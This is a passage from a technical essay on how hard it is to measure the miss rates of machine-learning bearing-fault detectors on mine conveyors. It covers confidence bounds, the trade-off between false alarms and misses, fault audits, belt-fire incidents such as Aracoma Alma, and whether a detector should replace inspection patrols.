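- after fine-tuning on about ten local faulty rollers
- with a model trained only on that mine's own data

If the shipped threshold still worked at the new site, most of the commissioning work would be unnecessary. If performance recovered at the second stage, the cause would be a simple shift in the scores, which a supplier could correct at any plant within weeks without waiting for a fault. If it recovered only at the third stage, every new site would need examples of its own faults, which is practical for idlers but hardly for drive pulleys. If the last stage beat the others everywhere, there would be little point in moving detectors between sites.

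## Can a miss rate be known from a handful of faults?

A crew that fits ten worn rollers to a conveyor and gets ten alarms may overestimate how much it has learned about the detector's miss rate. The miss rate is the most important figure for anyone who relies on the detector, and the hardest to measure. An engineer can collect thousands of recordings of healthy machinery in a week and count the false alarms, but faults are rare, so there are few chances to count misses. A miss in service is also easy to overlook because it raises no alarm.

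### No misses in thirty faults

If a detector misses each fault with probability m, and missing one fault doesn't change the odds of missing the next, its chance of catching all n faults is (1 − m)^n. A detector that misses 20% of faults will still catch ten out of ten about 11% of the time, so a perfect result on ten faulty rollers doesn't rule out a miss rate of 20%.

To find the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for m:

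(1 − m)^n = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper 95% confidence limit. If the true miss rate were any higher, a test would catch every fault less than one time in twenty.

| Faults tested, none missed | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

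A detector that catches all 30 faults in a test could still have a miss rate as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 faults with no misses, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. The shortcut in the last column is the "rule of three", which Hanley published in 1983. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who may otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

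Other industries use the same arithmetic to design tests. One of NASA's methods for showing that an inspection finds cracks requires 29 flawed specimens. *Summary of U.S. Army Seeded Fault Tests for Helicopter Bearings* (Prinzinger and Rickmeyer, 2016) describes a target of 90% detection with 90% confidence, which takes 22 bearings because 0.9^22 is just under 0.1.

A good detector will often fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 5%, half the rate the 29-fault test is meant to exclude, has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 faults. A single miss in 30 faults raises the upper limit to 14.9%, and bringing it back under 10% would take a total of 46 faults with only that one miss. The formula doesn't apply to a perfect score obtained by lowering the threshold until the last fault trips the alarm, because those faults helped to set the threshold.

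### Thirty recordings of one bearing

The n in the formula is the number of independent faults, but most studies count recordings. For example, cutting the Case Western Reserve recordings of 18 faulty bearings at four loads into one-second clips gives 720 faulty clips. If a detector caught them all, using n = 720 would give an upper limit of 0.4% on the miss rate, while using n = 18, the number of faulty bearings, would give 15%.

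Clips from one bearing share its damage, its mounting and its distance from the sensor, so a detector that misses the first clip will probably miss the rest. Statisticians express this as an effective number of samples:

effective number = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of clips, k is the number from each bearing, and ρ is the correlation between results for two clips of the same bearing. With ten bearings, 30 clips from each and a correlation of 0.9, the 300 clips give about as much information as 11 independent ones. Similarly, ten rollers from one bad batch, or ten that failed after the same flood, may sound so alike that they count as little more than one.

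This matters for the test of pulley bearings on 61 conveyors. Bauler and colleagues held back a fifth of their groups of measurement points, roughly 110 points, and about 29% of all their samples were faulty. If those shares carried over to the test set, it had about 410 faulty samples from perhaps 32 worn bearings. Missing 10% of 410 independent faults would put the upper limit on the miss rate at 13%, but missing 3 of 32 bearings puts it at about 22%. The researchers also set the 90% detection rate in advance as a target and took the false-alarm rate at that point from the test data, so a mine using the same threshold could get a different detection rate. They add that the analysts' labels are partly subjective because of high staff turnover.

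The severity of the faults matters too. Large cracks are easier to find than small ones, so engineers who test inspections plot the probability of detection against crack size. The damage-tolerance handbook from AFGROW, a program for predicting crack growth, explains that cracks an inspector is almost certain to find or almost certain to miss add very little information. A conveyor test with 25 seized rollers and 5 early bearing pits therefore has a sample of only 5 faults for measuring early detection. Even if the detector catches all five, its miss rate for early faults could be as high as 45%.

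### Three failed helicopter bearings

An engineer with few recorded faults can make an assumption instead. Prinzinger and Rickmeyer describe how the Army did this for hanger bearings, which support the shaft that drives a helicopter's tail rotor. If one fails, the pilot loses directional control. The engineers had vibration readings for 22 bearings, but only three needed immediate replacement. The readings for those three were 40.4, 47.5 and 49.5.

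The engineers fitted a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve widely used for lifetimes and strengths, to the three readings. They calculated from it that a threshold of 31.9 would detect 90% of such bearings with 90% confidence. Without the curve, catching three out of three shows only that the miss rate is below 54%, at the same confidence. Most of the claimed certainty comes from the assumed shape of the curve, and three readings are too few to rule out a fourth failing bearing that reads 15. One healthy bearing read 48.8, higher than two of the three failed ones.

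Even with the threshold, the Army required crews to check by hand every 250 flight hours for movement between the bearing and its housing, and required the engineers to audit the fleet's data every year to confirm that the threshold still met the target.

### One real alarm in 22

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms. Bauler and colleagues' best model had a false-alarm rate of 19% at a detection rate of 90%. If a mine used it on 1,000 measurement points, 10 of them faulty, it would catch 9 faults and miss 1. It would also raise alarms at about 188 of the 990 healthy points, so only 9 of 197 alarms, or about 1 in 22, would be real.

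With detection rate D, false-alarm rate F and prevalence p, the share of alarms that are real is

D p / (D p + F (1 − p))

In the researchers' own data, where prevalence was 29%, the same formula gives 66%.

For half of the mine's alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 19% to 0.9%. The rough bell-curve model used earlier for this detector gives a detection rate of about 44% at that threshold. The crew would make few wasted trips, but the detector would miss more than half of the faults.

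Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a particularly bad guide here. Vieira and colleagues write it as 1 − (1 − p)F − p × (miss rate), so misses hardly affect it when faults are rare. On the 1,000 points, the detector that finds nine faults is 81% accurate, while one that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) found that 42 of 68 studies reported accuracy, more than any other measure, and recommends that studies of safety-critical equipment report at least the miss rate.

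A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss many faults. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested camera inspection of manufactured parts. The best combination of camera and model had an average AUROC of 0.974 but caught only 70.7% of the small defects at its threshold. Deng repeated the test three times with different healthy images for training and for setting the threshold. AUROC hardly changed, but the number of defects caught ranged from 15 to 29 out of the same 33.

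The bound for zero misses also applies to false alarms, and Deng uses it to show that 150 healthy images are too few to support a false-alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, which takes 299. A factory can photograph that many good parts in a morning but may need years to collect as many different defects.

### What a miss costs

The choice of threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let P be the probability that a part is faulty, given its reading. If the system raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − P) × C_F, where C_F is the cost of a false alarm, such as a wasted trip. If it stays silent, the expected cost is P × C_M, where C_M is the cost of a miss. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

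(1 − P) C_F < P C_M

which rearranges to

P > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a missed fault and a false alarm cost the same, the system should raise an alarm only when a fault is more likely than not. If a missed fault costs 50 times as much, the system should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. By that standard, the 197 alarms above are worth investigating as a group, because 4.6% of them are real.

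The table applies the rule to the same 1,000 points, using the bell-curve model with an AUROC of 0.94.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Alarm when fault probability exceeds | Faults caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 9% | 5.2 | 16 |
| 50 | 2% | 7.8 | 78 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 9.7 | 355 |

Even when a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest threshold misses more than a fifth of the faults. Catching nine faults and missing one, with 188 false alarms, would cost as much as 238 false alarms (188 plus 50 for the miss), compared with about 186 at the cheapest threshold.

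The rule needs a true probability, and a model's output usually isn't one. A model trained on data where 29% of samples are faulty will overstate the risk in a mine where 1% are. The correction is to multiply the odds that the model gives by the ratio of the odds of a fault in the two places:

(0.01 / 0.99) / (0.29 / 0.71) = 0.025

An output of 50% from such a model means a probability of about 2.4% in the mine. The 2% threshold corresponds to an output of about 45%, so an engineer who set the alarm at an output of 2% would flag far too many healthy points. The correction assumes that only the prevalence differs between the two places, which is doubtful after a move to another site.

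For an ordinary idler, a maintenance manager can estimate the cost ratio from the price of a roller, the damage to the belt and an hour of a fitter's time. Nobody can price an injury in the same way. The maintenance budget pays for false alarms, but the person working beside the belt bears the risk of a miss. The manager who gains from a higher threshold therefore shouldn't be the only one to choose it, and an engineer who tunes the model has even less authority to choose it alone.

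Every threshold implies a ratio of how bad a miss is to how bad a false alarm is. Under the bell-curve model, setting the pulley detector to catch 90% of faults at 1% prevalence implies a ratio of about 150. The researchers chose 90% to compare models, and a mine that copied it would adopt that ratio without having discussed it.

The Army starts with the requirement instead. According to Dempsey and Brandon (2013), in *Validation of Helicopter Gear Condition Indicators Using Seeded Fault Tests*, its handbook sets acceptable detection and false-alarm rates, which engineers should consider in light of how critical the part is. When the engineers calculated a hanger-bearing threshold lower than the one in use, they checked how many bearings crews would have to remove from operating aircraft. At a mine, managers, safety staff and the workers' representatives could first agree on the highest tolerable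 miss rate, then use it to determine how many false alarms to accept.

A very high ratio isn't necessarily the safe choice, because the extra false alarms teach crews to ignore alarms and expose fitters to some risk by sending them out to a conveyor.

### Ten days at 30%

A miss today matters less if the detector gets another chance tomorrow. If it detects a fault with probability d on each day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in k days is

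1 − (1 − d)^k

A detector that has a 30% chance of catching a fault each day will catch 97% of faults within ten days. This is the best argument for continuous monitoring with cheap sensors, since a mediocre detector that checks every day can outperform an excellent one that checks once a month. But the P-F interval limits the number of checks. If the interval is ten days, a robot that inspects once a week gets one or two chances to catch the fault.

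The days are rarely independent. The detector may have missed a fault on Monday because the belt was running empty, and then Tuesday offers a new chance. But it may have missed the fault because the sensor sits on the wrong side of the frame or because the damage makes no sound in the recorded frequency range, and then Tuesday will be the same. Suppose one fault in ten is invisible to the sensor for such reasons and the detector catches the other nine at 30% a day. The share still missed after ten days is

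0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7^10 = 0.125

So 12.5% of faults are missed instead of 3%. After 30 days, 10% are still missed, and further checking will not reduce that share. Only a different kind of sensor or an inspector could find the remaining faults.

False alarms also add up over repeated checks. With a false-alarm rate of 1% a day and independent days, 9.6% of healthy idlers would trigger at least one alarm in ten days. Sending someone only after a second alarm would cut that share to 0.4%, but it would reduce the share of visible faults caught in ten days from 97% to 85%.

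Few studies of machines measure whether missed faults come in runs. The closest example comes from electricity networks, where protection systems must cut off a faulty line within a fraction of a second. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) evaluated detectors on 9,022 simulated or recorded episodes, with false trips held to about one in a thousand. A difference of only 0.0007 in AUROC came with a roughly 280-fold difference in the rate of missed trips on developed faults.

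The researchers also measured the longest run of consecutive misses during each fault, because a detector can pick up a fault and then drop it again. One detector tripped early on the unbalanced faults it detected, so it would have looked good on reaction time alone, but it missed 38.3% of the time windows with a developed fault.

A mine can do the same with its own records. Each time a crew confirms a failed roller, an engineer can check its daily scores and mark the days without an alarm. Scattered days without an alarm suggest that a lower threshold or more frequent checks would help. Six weeks without any alarm suggest that the sensor can't detect that kind of fault at that position. If an alarm starts and then stops, the roller may still be failing, since the high-frequency signal can fade as a bearing gets worse.

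### Finding the faults that raised no alarm

All of these calculations need confirmed faults, including some that the detector missed. Engineers have four main ways to get them, and each has a serious weakness.

They can open the parts that crews replace. A mine that replaces 40 rollers a day could examine 299 in about eight working days. Not all of them would be faulty, but collecting enough faulty ones is feasible for idlers. The trade site Bulk Online notes that idler rolls are sealed units that fitters can't normally take apart intact, but the damage matters little when the rollers are being scrapped anyway.

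The more serious objection, as with the silent run at a new plant, is that faults nobody noticed stay on the conveyor. Suppose a mine has 100 failing rollers and the detector flags 60. The crew replaces those, plus 10 others that an inspector heard. Opening all 70 would suggest a detection rate of 86%, but the true rate is 60%. The Army's records have the same bias. Between 2009 and 2011, its engineers took apart eight hanger bearings whose monitor readings had suggested damage, and seven turned out to be healthy. Those results are useful evidence about false alarms, but not about bearings that were failing without an alarm.

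Seeding faults avoids this bias, because the engineer knows where every fault is. Army laboratories simulated a line of pitting on the inner ring of some bearings, corroded others with salt water and contaminated others with sand. On one of the test stands, however, the load on the bearing was lighter than in flight. Dempsey and Brandon cite a study of oil-cooler bearings from two Black Hawk helicopters, in which the same kind of reading responded differently to the damaged bearings on the aircraft than on a test stand. A detection rate measured on a stand may therefore be wrong for the machine in service.

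One proposal is to start with gears that failed naturally in service, then overload new gears on a rig until they develop the same kind of pitting. The minimum number of tests, estimated from the service data, is nine. But nine tests are enough only to show that damaged and healthy gears give different readings on average. Even if a detector caught all nine faults, its miss rate could still be as high as 28% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

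The choice of seeded faults can also spoil a test. Prosser (2023), presenting NASA's re-analysis of crack-detection data from the 1970s, reports that the original researchers used the same set of cracks for every inspection method, which left some methods without enough cracks of a suitable size. They also used only cracked specimens, so nobody could estimate how often an inspector would report a crack that wasn't there.

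A third option is to audit parts that raised no alarm. This is the only method that checks directly for misses, but it requires inspecting a very large number of parts. In the example with 1,000 measurement points, 803 raised no alarm and one of those is faulty. Opening 100 of those 803 bearings at random would find the fault about one time in eight.

Even an audit that finds no faults can also leave the miss rate uncertain. If engineers open 299 silent parts and find no fault, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of silent parts are faulty. But 1% of 803 silent parts is 8 faults, and if the detector caught 9 and missed 8, its detection rate would be only 53%. Auditing more of the parts that scored just below the threshold would find misses faster, though it would overlook faults that barely affect the score.

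Prinzinger and Rickmeyer mention a cheaper alternative that the Army was considering, which was to count a bearing as healthy, without opening it, after enough flight hours of normal readings. That may be reasonable for estimating false alarms, but it can't be used to estimate misses, because a bearing with a fault that the monitor can't detect would also give normal readings and be recorded as healthy.

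The fourth option is to pool records from many machines or sites. Ten mines with 30 confirmed faults each would together have 300, enough to show a miss rate below 1% if the detector missed none. But the pooled rate may not match the rate at any one mine. If the detector missed three faults, all at the same mine, the pooled miss rate would be 1% and the rate at that mine 10%. Pooled records therefore need to include the site, sensor and type of part for every fault, to show whether the misses are concentrated in any of them.

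Pooling works best when the machines are nearly identical, as in the Army's fleet, where over 98% of the helicopters of this model in service carry the same monitor. Even in that fleet, engineers who took apart 14 suspect bearings from 2007 to 2011 found only three that needed immediate replacement. The bearings came from the swashplate, the assembly that passes the pilot's controls to the main rotor. At that rate, collecting 29 such faulty bearings would take almost half a century.

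## What a missed fault does to equipment and workers

Most missed bearing faults on a conveyor ruin a roller and some belt rubber. A few start fires, and an underground belt fire can kill people far from the failed part. To weigh missed faults against false alarms, a mine needs a rough estimate of how often a minor failure becomes deadly.

### From a seized roller to a burning belt

According to *Designing a Multivariate Belt Conveyor Idler Stall Detection and Identification System*, the drag of a seized idler can damage the belt until the belt or the whole conveyor fails. The roller's steel shell also wears, and once it wears through, its edge can slit the belt lengthwise. A roller that breaks out of its frame on a raised gantry falls on whatever is underneath. Even if nobody gets hurt, the stoppage is expensive. Wilson of Mining3 gave CSIRO the example of a plant that turns over a million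 dollars a day, where an eight-hour shutdown delays about a third of a million dollars in turnover.

A faulty roller heats up only modestly at first. *Thermal infrared imaging for conveyor roller fault detection in coal mines* reports temperatures from a coal mine over an hour of running. Healthy idlers warmed up for about ten minutes and then stayed nearly steady. A damaged bearing ran about 7 °C hotter than a healthy one, and the surface of a jammed roller about 8 °C hotter. A rise of 8 °C is not enough to start a fire without some further change.

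If a fault is missed, the rubbing may get worse. In *Experimental study on frictional heating due to return idler seizure failure*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues studied a jammed return idler, one of the rollers under the empty belt, on a test rig and in simulation. Its temperature varied with belt speed and the surrounding air temperature. They say this kind of seizure is one of the main causes of conveyor fires.

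The bearing may instead collapse. *Fatal Underground Coal Mine Fire*, by Murray, Pogue and colleagues (2007) for the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), describes how metal then grinds on metal until the parts glow or even melt, and grease boils out of the housing, ignites in the air and drips onto whatever lies below. International Coal News' *Bearing failure causes conveyor fire* reports that an idler bearing in New South Wales failed early and friction set its grease alight.

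Stopping the belt removes the friction but not the heat already in the metal. AMSJ's *Fire accident at underground coal mine* describes three miners who smelled smoke, turned back and found a return roller giving off smoke and sparks. They switched off the belt and went for an extinguisher. When they got back, a flame 15 to 20 cm long was burning at the end of the roller.

Belts in US underground coal mines have to pass a flame test. Murray and colleagues thought it very unlikely that friction alone had set such a belt on fire, because rubbing gives less intense heat than the test's Bunsen burner. Loose coal, coal dust, grease and belt shavings catch fire far more easily, and the fire can then spread to the belt. In large-scale tests reported in *Fire Detection for Conveyor Belt Entries*, Litton, Lazzara and Perzak (1991) heated a pile of coal electrically until it burst into flame, and the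 flames ignited a belt 5 to 10 cm above it. A federal panel that advised MSHA found that fires kept occurring on belts the agency had accepted, and recommended a stricter test.

Belt fires kill mainly through smoke. According to *Chemical compounds released by combustion of polymer composites flat belts*, rubber belts can give off carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide. A mine's ventilation carries these gases to the people downwind. In *Smoke characteristics of conveyor-belt fires in U-shaped belt-conveyor roadways*, Ding and Wu (2026) burned 10 cm squares of flame-retardant belt in a model tunnel and measured carbon monoxide 4 m downwind. At an air speed of 0.4 m/s, it peaked at 453 parts per million (ppm). At 1.6 m/s the peak was 175 ppm, but the estimated flow of carbon monoxide was 54% higher because much more air was moving. Stronger ventilation can therefore lower the reading on a gas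 sensor while carrying more carbon monoxide towards workers.

Ding and Wu trace two recent Chinese disasters to jammed idlers. At the Songzao mine in 2020, friction between an idler and the belt ignited coal that had piled up. Rescuers brought out 17 people, only one of them alive, according to DW's *Fire at Chinese coal mine kills 16* (2020). At the Shanjiaoshu mine in 2023, the friction ignited coal dust and a belt that wasn't flame-retardant, and the fumes killed workers downwind. MSHA's *Preventing ignitions and explosions* also lists a stuck belt roller among the heat sources that can set off flammable gas or coal dust.

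### How often belts burn

Counts of fires are much easier to find than counts of torn belts or falling rollers. US underground coal mines had 15 to 20 fires a year in the 1970s and about five a year in the early 2000s, according to *Fire Control and Suppression*, a page by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The average then rose to nine a year for 2007 to 2009. *Conveyor belt entry fire hazards and control* (Verakis, 2009) reports that 15–20% of fires start in belt entries, the tunnels that house conveyors. At the 2000s rates, that is one or two reported belt-entry fires a year nationwide.

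Schmidt's *Increasing safety through belt fire study* reports that MSHA engineer William Francart reviewed 61 belt fires from 1980 to 2005 and linked as many as 17 to frictional heating. Friction started fires along the belt as often as at the drives, so about half of these fires began on the long stretches where a sensor for every bearing is hardest to afford.

Francart's totals cover only fires that burned for more than 30 minutes after discovery. The reporting limit has since dropped to 10 minutes, as Verakis notes, so part of the later rise may come from fires that the old limit excluded.

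The New South Wales (NSW) Resources Regulator's weekly summaries include much smaller fires. In *Weekly incident summary week ending 1 March 2024* (2024), a deputy, an official who inspects the workings, smelled burning and measured 4 ppm of carbon monoxide with a handheld detector. The deputy followed the belt and found a ball of material about 20 cm across burning on it. An idler had failed. In *Weekly incident summary week ending 10 October 2025* (2025), a worker installing roof support smelled burning and found a small flame at an idler bearing.

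A fire can restart after it has been put out. NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly incident summary week ending 9 November 2024* (2024) describes how a deputy found a collapsed return roller, used an extinguisher and set a fire watch. The fire restarted days later, according to Safe to Work's *NSW coal mine fire reignited three days later*.

These fires show that failing rollers still get past whatever monitoring and inspection the mines have. People found all of the fires, mostly by smell, but that doesn't prove that people detect faults better than sensors do, because a fault that a sensor catches early doesn't become a fire and so doesn't appear in the summaries.

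Deaths are rare and tend to come several at a time. NIOSH's *Fire Fighting* reports more than 150 underground mine fires in the United States since 2000, three of which led to methane explosions. It mentions two deaths from a conveyor belt fire in West Virginia in 2006.

### Aracoma Alma, 19 January 2006

Those two deaths happened in a fire at the Aracoma Alma mine. The mine had no machine-learning detector, and the part that failed wasn't a bearing. The fire is still useful to study because there were plenty of warnings, and Murray and colleagues reconstructed it almost minute by minute from sensor logs and interviews.

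The mine used a longwall, a machine that cuts along a wide coal face and retreats as it goes. The conveyor behind it gets shorter as the face retreats, so a storage unit holds the spare belt in loops between pulleys on movable carriages. When one of a carriage's two latches failed to release, the carriage sat askew, and the belt ran off line and rubbed against a bearing housing.

At about 10 a.m. the belt examiner saw haze near the unit. He suspected a drive motor and checked bearing temperatures four times during his shift, but found nothing abnormal. The examiner who took over that afternoon also noticed haze, then found the crooked carriage and light smoke. He tried to straighten the carriage, apparently with the belt still running, and phoned for tools. At about 5:05 p.m. he stopped the belt to avoid damaging it. Soon afterwards he saw glowing embers where it had been rubbing.

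From then on almost every protection failed:

- The mine had never installed sprinklers over the storage unit.
- The fire hose had the wrong thread for the outlet, and when the examiner opened the valve, no water came out.
- Three fire extinguishers failed to put out the fire.
- Workers had earlier removed walls that separated the conveyor tunnel from the escape route, so the smoke flowed into it.
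- The section where 12 miners were working had no carbon monoxide alarm.

A gas sensor near the fire reached its alarm level at 5:14 p.m. The dispatcher on the surface acknowledged the alarm but didn't pass it on. When he later tried to call the 12 miners, nobody answered, so at 5:39 he stopped their conveyor remotely to get their attention. Their foreman phoned to ask why it had stopped and got the order to leave, about 28 minutes after the alarm.

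The crew drove into dense black smoke in the escape route. Ten of them felt their way through an unmarked door to clean air. Don Bragg and Ellery Hatfield did not reach it, and searchers found their bodies two days later.

The mine had already had a similar fire on 23 December, when a carriage in the same unit went askew and belt shavings caught fire underneath. The miner who put that fire out noticed that the water pressure was low and the hose didn't fit. Six days later, shavings and coal caught fire beside another conveyor, where a roller bearing was believed to have been failing. In January, examiners kept recording hazards along the longwall belt, mainly coal and dust that needed cleaning up. The records for 38 of 56 examinations listed no corrective action.

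A detector built to find bearing faults would probably not have helped, since the bearings were at normal temperatures. One trained only on data from normal operation might have flagged the rubbing belt hours earlier. But the mine already had enough information to stop the belt, because two people had seen the haze and one of them had found its cause before there was a fire. The mine also lacked water, intact walls and an established practice of evacuating people.

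### A pulley that melted at 45 °C

At Aracoma Alma, the sensors nearest the fire worked but the response failed. NSW Resources Regulator's *Conveyor pulley failures initiate fires* (2019) describes the opposite problem in two incidents at underground coal mines.

In one incident, a main conveyor stopped when its emergency pull-cord tripped. A worker who went to look found the tail pulley seven metres from its mounting, with molten metal around the mount plates. The pulley's temperature probe had trip levels of 65 °C or 85 °C, but its reading had risen only from 33 °C to 45 °C. A previous vibration survey had found nothing wrong, and the carbon monoxide monitor registered a rise of just 1 ppm. A camera had recorded a glow for 50 seconds before the pulley broke loose, but nobody knew this until somebody reviewed the footage.

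Metal doesn't melt at 45 °C, so the probe was measuring something much cooler than the failing part. The regulator advised mines to consider where each device sits relative to the heat source. An alarm set at 10 °C above the usual reading would have gone off here, though it would need to allow for the conveyor's normal warming after a start. A model trained on healthy running could account for that warming, but only if the probe is close enough to the heat source to detect the heat.

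The vibration survey raises more doubt about learned detectors, because many of them rely on vibration. The regulator does not date the survey, so the damage may have started afterwards. If it had already started, trained people with the right instrument missed it.

In the other incident, a worker found a hot bearing in a tension pulley during an inspection. Three months earlier, a crew had changed the pulley and was supposed to fit a new temperature probe, but they refitted the faulty old one and left the new one tied up nearby. Nobody noticed that the reading didn't rise when the conveyor ran or fall when it stopped. Software could easily check for that, and this check would be worth having even in a plant with no machine-learning detector.

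### What crews do when an alarm goes off

No controlled studies appear to have examined how conveyor crews respond to automated alarms. Nam and colleagues plausibly state that a high false-alarm rate undermines trust in a monitoring system, but they didn't test it. The closest evidence is the sensor log from the Aracoma Alma mine, which Murray and colleagues compared with the mine's records and the miners' accounts. The system gave an alert at 5 ppm of carbon monoxide and an alarm at 10 ppm.

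| Date | What the sensors registered | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2005 | Alerts and alarms at 11 sensors, up to 107 ppm, the top of the scale | Made no log entry; the longwall kept producing |
| 23 December 2005 | Alarms at 2 sensors, up to 46 ppm | Sent a miner, who put out a fire in about 30 minutes |
| 29 December 2005 | Alarms at 6 sensors, up to 107 ppm | Sent two miners, who put out a fire in 30 to 45 minutes; the belt kept running |
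| 19 January 2006, 2:13 and 11:16 a.m. | Two alerts at one sensor, each lasting about a minute | Recorded no investigation |
| 19 January 2006, 5:14 p.m. | Alarms at 2 sensors within about two minutes | Acknowledged the first; ordered the evacuation 28 minutes after it |

The table covers one badly run mine and leaves out the routine alerts that filled most of its log, so it doesn't show how often staff ignored alarms. It does show that ignoring them wasn't the only problem. In both December fires the dispatcher sent someone and the fire went out, but the staff treated each alarm as a job for whoever was nearest, and people downwind kept working. On 23 December the foreman told the miner at the scene not to say "fire" over the mine phone, in case it alarmed the others.

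On 19 January the dispatcher had an understandable reason for not passing on the alarm. He was on the phone with the man standing next to the fire when the alarm came in, so it seemed to add nothing. But 12 miners had no alarm of their own, and it should have been their signal to leave.

Equipment problems made it harder to respond well to the fire. The dispatcher also handed out supplies and lamps in rooms where he couldn't see or hear the alarms. The alarm unit on the longwall had a disconnected battery, which cut its light by more than 98% and its sound by 68%, and at least one operator there didn't know the unit existed. Another sensor had lost contact with the computer 38 times that day before anyone detected the fire, and nobody recorded investigating why.

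After the deaths, MSHA (2006) advised mines to treat every alarm as a fire until somebody proves otherwise. That is sensible for a gas alarm that rarely goes off. A bearing detector with dozens of false alarms a day would make the advice impossible to follow, so a mine needs to keep the two kinds of alarm separate.

Problems with withdrawing miners came up again after Aracoma Alma. International Coal News reported a belt fire at the Road Fork 51 mine in West Virginia, where inspectors happened to arrive as the fire was starting. Kevin Stricklin, MSHA's head of coal, called the timing lucky and wasn't sure what would have happened without the inspectors.

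### A thousand bearing failures

An event tree multiplies the probabilities along such a chain to estimate how often the whole chain occurs. As an invented example, suppose a mine has 1,000 bearing failures a year, and inspectors on patrol catch 80% of them before the roller seizes. One seizure in 100 starts a fire, and fire protection fails one time in ten. Patrols would miss 200 failures a year, which would start two fires, and an average of 0.2 fires a year would get out of control. The table compares these patrols with a detector that misses 10% of the failures.

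| Arrangement | Seizures a year | Fires a year | Uncontrolled fires a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols alone | 200 | 2 | 0.2 (one in 5 years) |
| Detector alone | 100 | 1 | 0.1 (one in 10 years) |
| Both | 20 | 0.2 | 0.02 (one in 50 years) |

Adding the detector to the patrols cuts uncontrolled fires tenfold. If the mine then withdraws the patrols, the detector alone only halves them compared with patrols alone.

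The last row assumes independence, meaning that patrols catch 80% of failures whether or not the detector catches them. That is optimistic, because an inspector who listens for bad bearings and a detector that uses microphones will both struggle to pick up a quiet fault beside a loud crusher. If patrols caught only 40% of the failures that the detector misses, the figure for both would be 0.06. If they caught none of them, it would be 0.1, the same as for the detector alone.

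The tree greatly exaggerates the absolute risk. Francart found about one to three reportable belt fires a year per 1,000 mines in most years, while the tree's 0.2 a year at each mine would mean 200. Probably far fewer than one seizure in 100 starts a fire. Changing that number scales every row equally, so the relative risks stay the same.

The number of uncontrolled fires in every row is also proportional to how often fire protection fails. If it fails every time instead of one time in ten, a mine with both a detector and patrols has 0.2 uncontrolled fires a year, the same as a mine with working sprinklers and no detector. Verakis warns that a single mismatch between hose and valve can make a fire impossible to put out. Spending a day trying every hose on every outlet may therefore improve safety more than a better model would, and it costs very little.

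### Fewer walks, or fewer eyes

The strongest safety argument for remote monitoring is that inspection is dangerous. Wilson told CSIRO that some mines employ up to eight people to walk the belts three or four times a day. With eight people, that is roughly 9,000 to 12,000 walks a year. Nam and colleagues describe inspectors who walk beside the running conveyor and strike the idler frames to listen for faults. Andrew Hames, whose company sells the fibre-optic system, argues that fewer walks would reduce fatigue, heat stress, exposure to noise and dust, and the risk of injury from moving machinery.

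The argument is sound, but neither CSIRO nor Nam and colleagues give injury figures to show how large the benefit is. An early warning also lets a crew replace a roller during a planned stop instead of rushing the repair, as the Aracoma Alma examiner did with his carriage. But every false alarm can send a fitter back to the belt.

Patrols can also deal with hazards that a detector trained on bearing faults isn't designed to recognize. On his way to the storage unit that afternoon, the same examiner shovelled up spilled coal, which a hot roller can set on fire. Safe to Work's *How this conveyor fire could have been prevented* describes a worker who detected smoke and found embers under a conveyor near its take-up, apparently because the belt had been rubbing. But patrols are far from perfect. The examiners at Aracoma Alma repeatedly failed to record the missing walls.

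Reliance on a detector can gradually reduce its benefit even if no one decides to end the patrols. Managers may shorten the walks because the system is monitoring the equipment, and crews may start to leave some alarms until the next day. The same event tree gives a rough estimate of this loss.

| What changes after installation | Uncontrolled fires a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing: full patrols, and crews act on every real alarm | 0.02 |
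| Thinner patrols catch 50% of failures instead of 80% | 0.05 |
| Crews act in time on only 80% of real alarms | 0.056 |
| Both of these | 0.14 |
| No patrols, and crews act on 80% of real alarms | 0.28 |

With both kinds of slippage, the detector cuts the mine's risk by only 30% from the original 0.2. Without patrols, the mine is worse off than before it bought the system. A detector that catches 90% of failures does better than patrols alone only if crews act in time on at least 89% of its real alarms.

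In the second row, a mine could cut its patrols enough to lower their catch rate from 80% to 50% and still have only a quarter of its original fire risk, as long as crews acted on the alarms. Inspectors would be spared many walks beside a moving belt. The remaining patrols should cover the places where the detector is weakest, such as those with loud background noise, spilled coal or rubbing belts.

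## May safety depend on a learned detector?

A mine that shortens its patrols because it has a fault detector is giving the detector safety credit, which means relying on it to keep people from harm. In the event tree for the invented mine, adding a detector to full patrols cut uncontrolled fires by a factor of ten, but replacing the patrols with a detector only halved the fires. Engineers disagree about whether a learned model should get any safety credit.

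### A maintenance aid or a layer of protection

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as an emergency stop. Many people in the field see a learned detector as a maintenance aid. In their view, it can help a planner choose which roller to change next, but protection has to come from simple devices whose failures engineers understand. On a conveyor, these are switches that trip when the belt slips, drifts or tears, along with temperature probes, gas sensors and emergency pull-cords. Railways similarly don't currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting an obstacle on the rails, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

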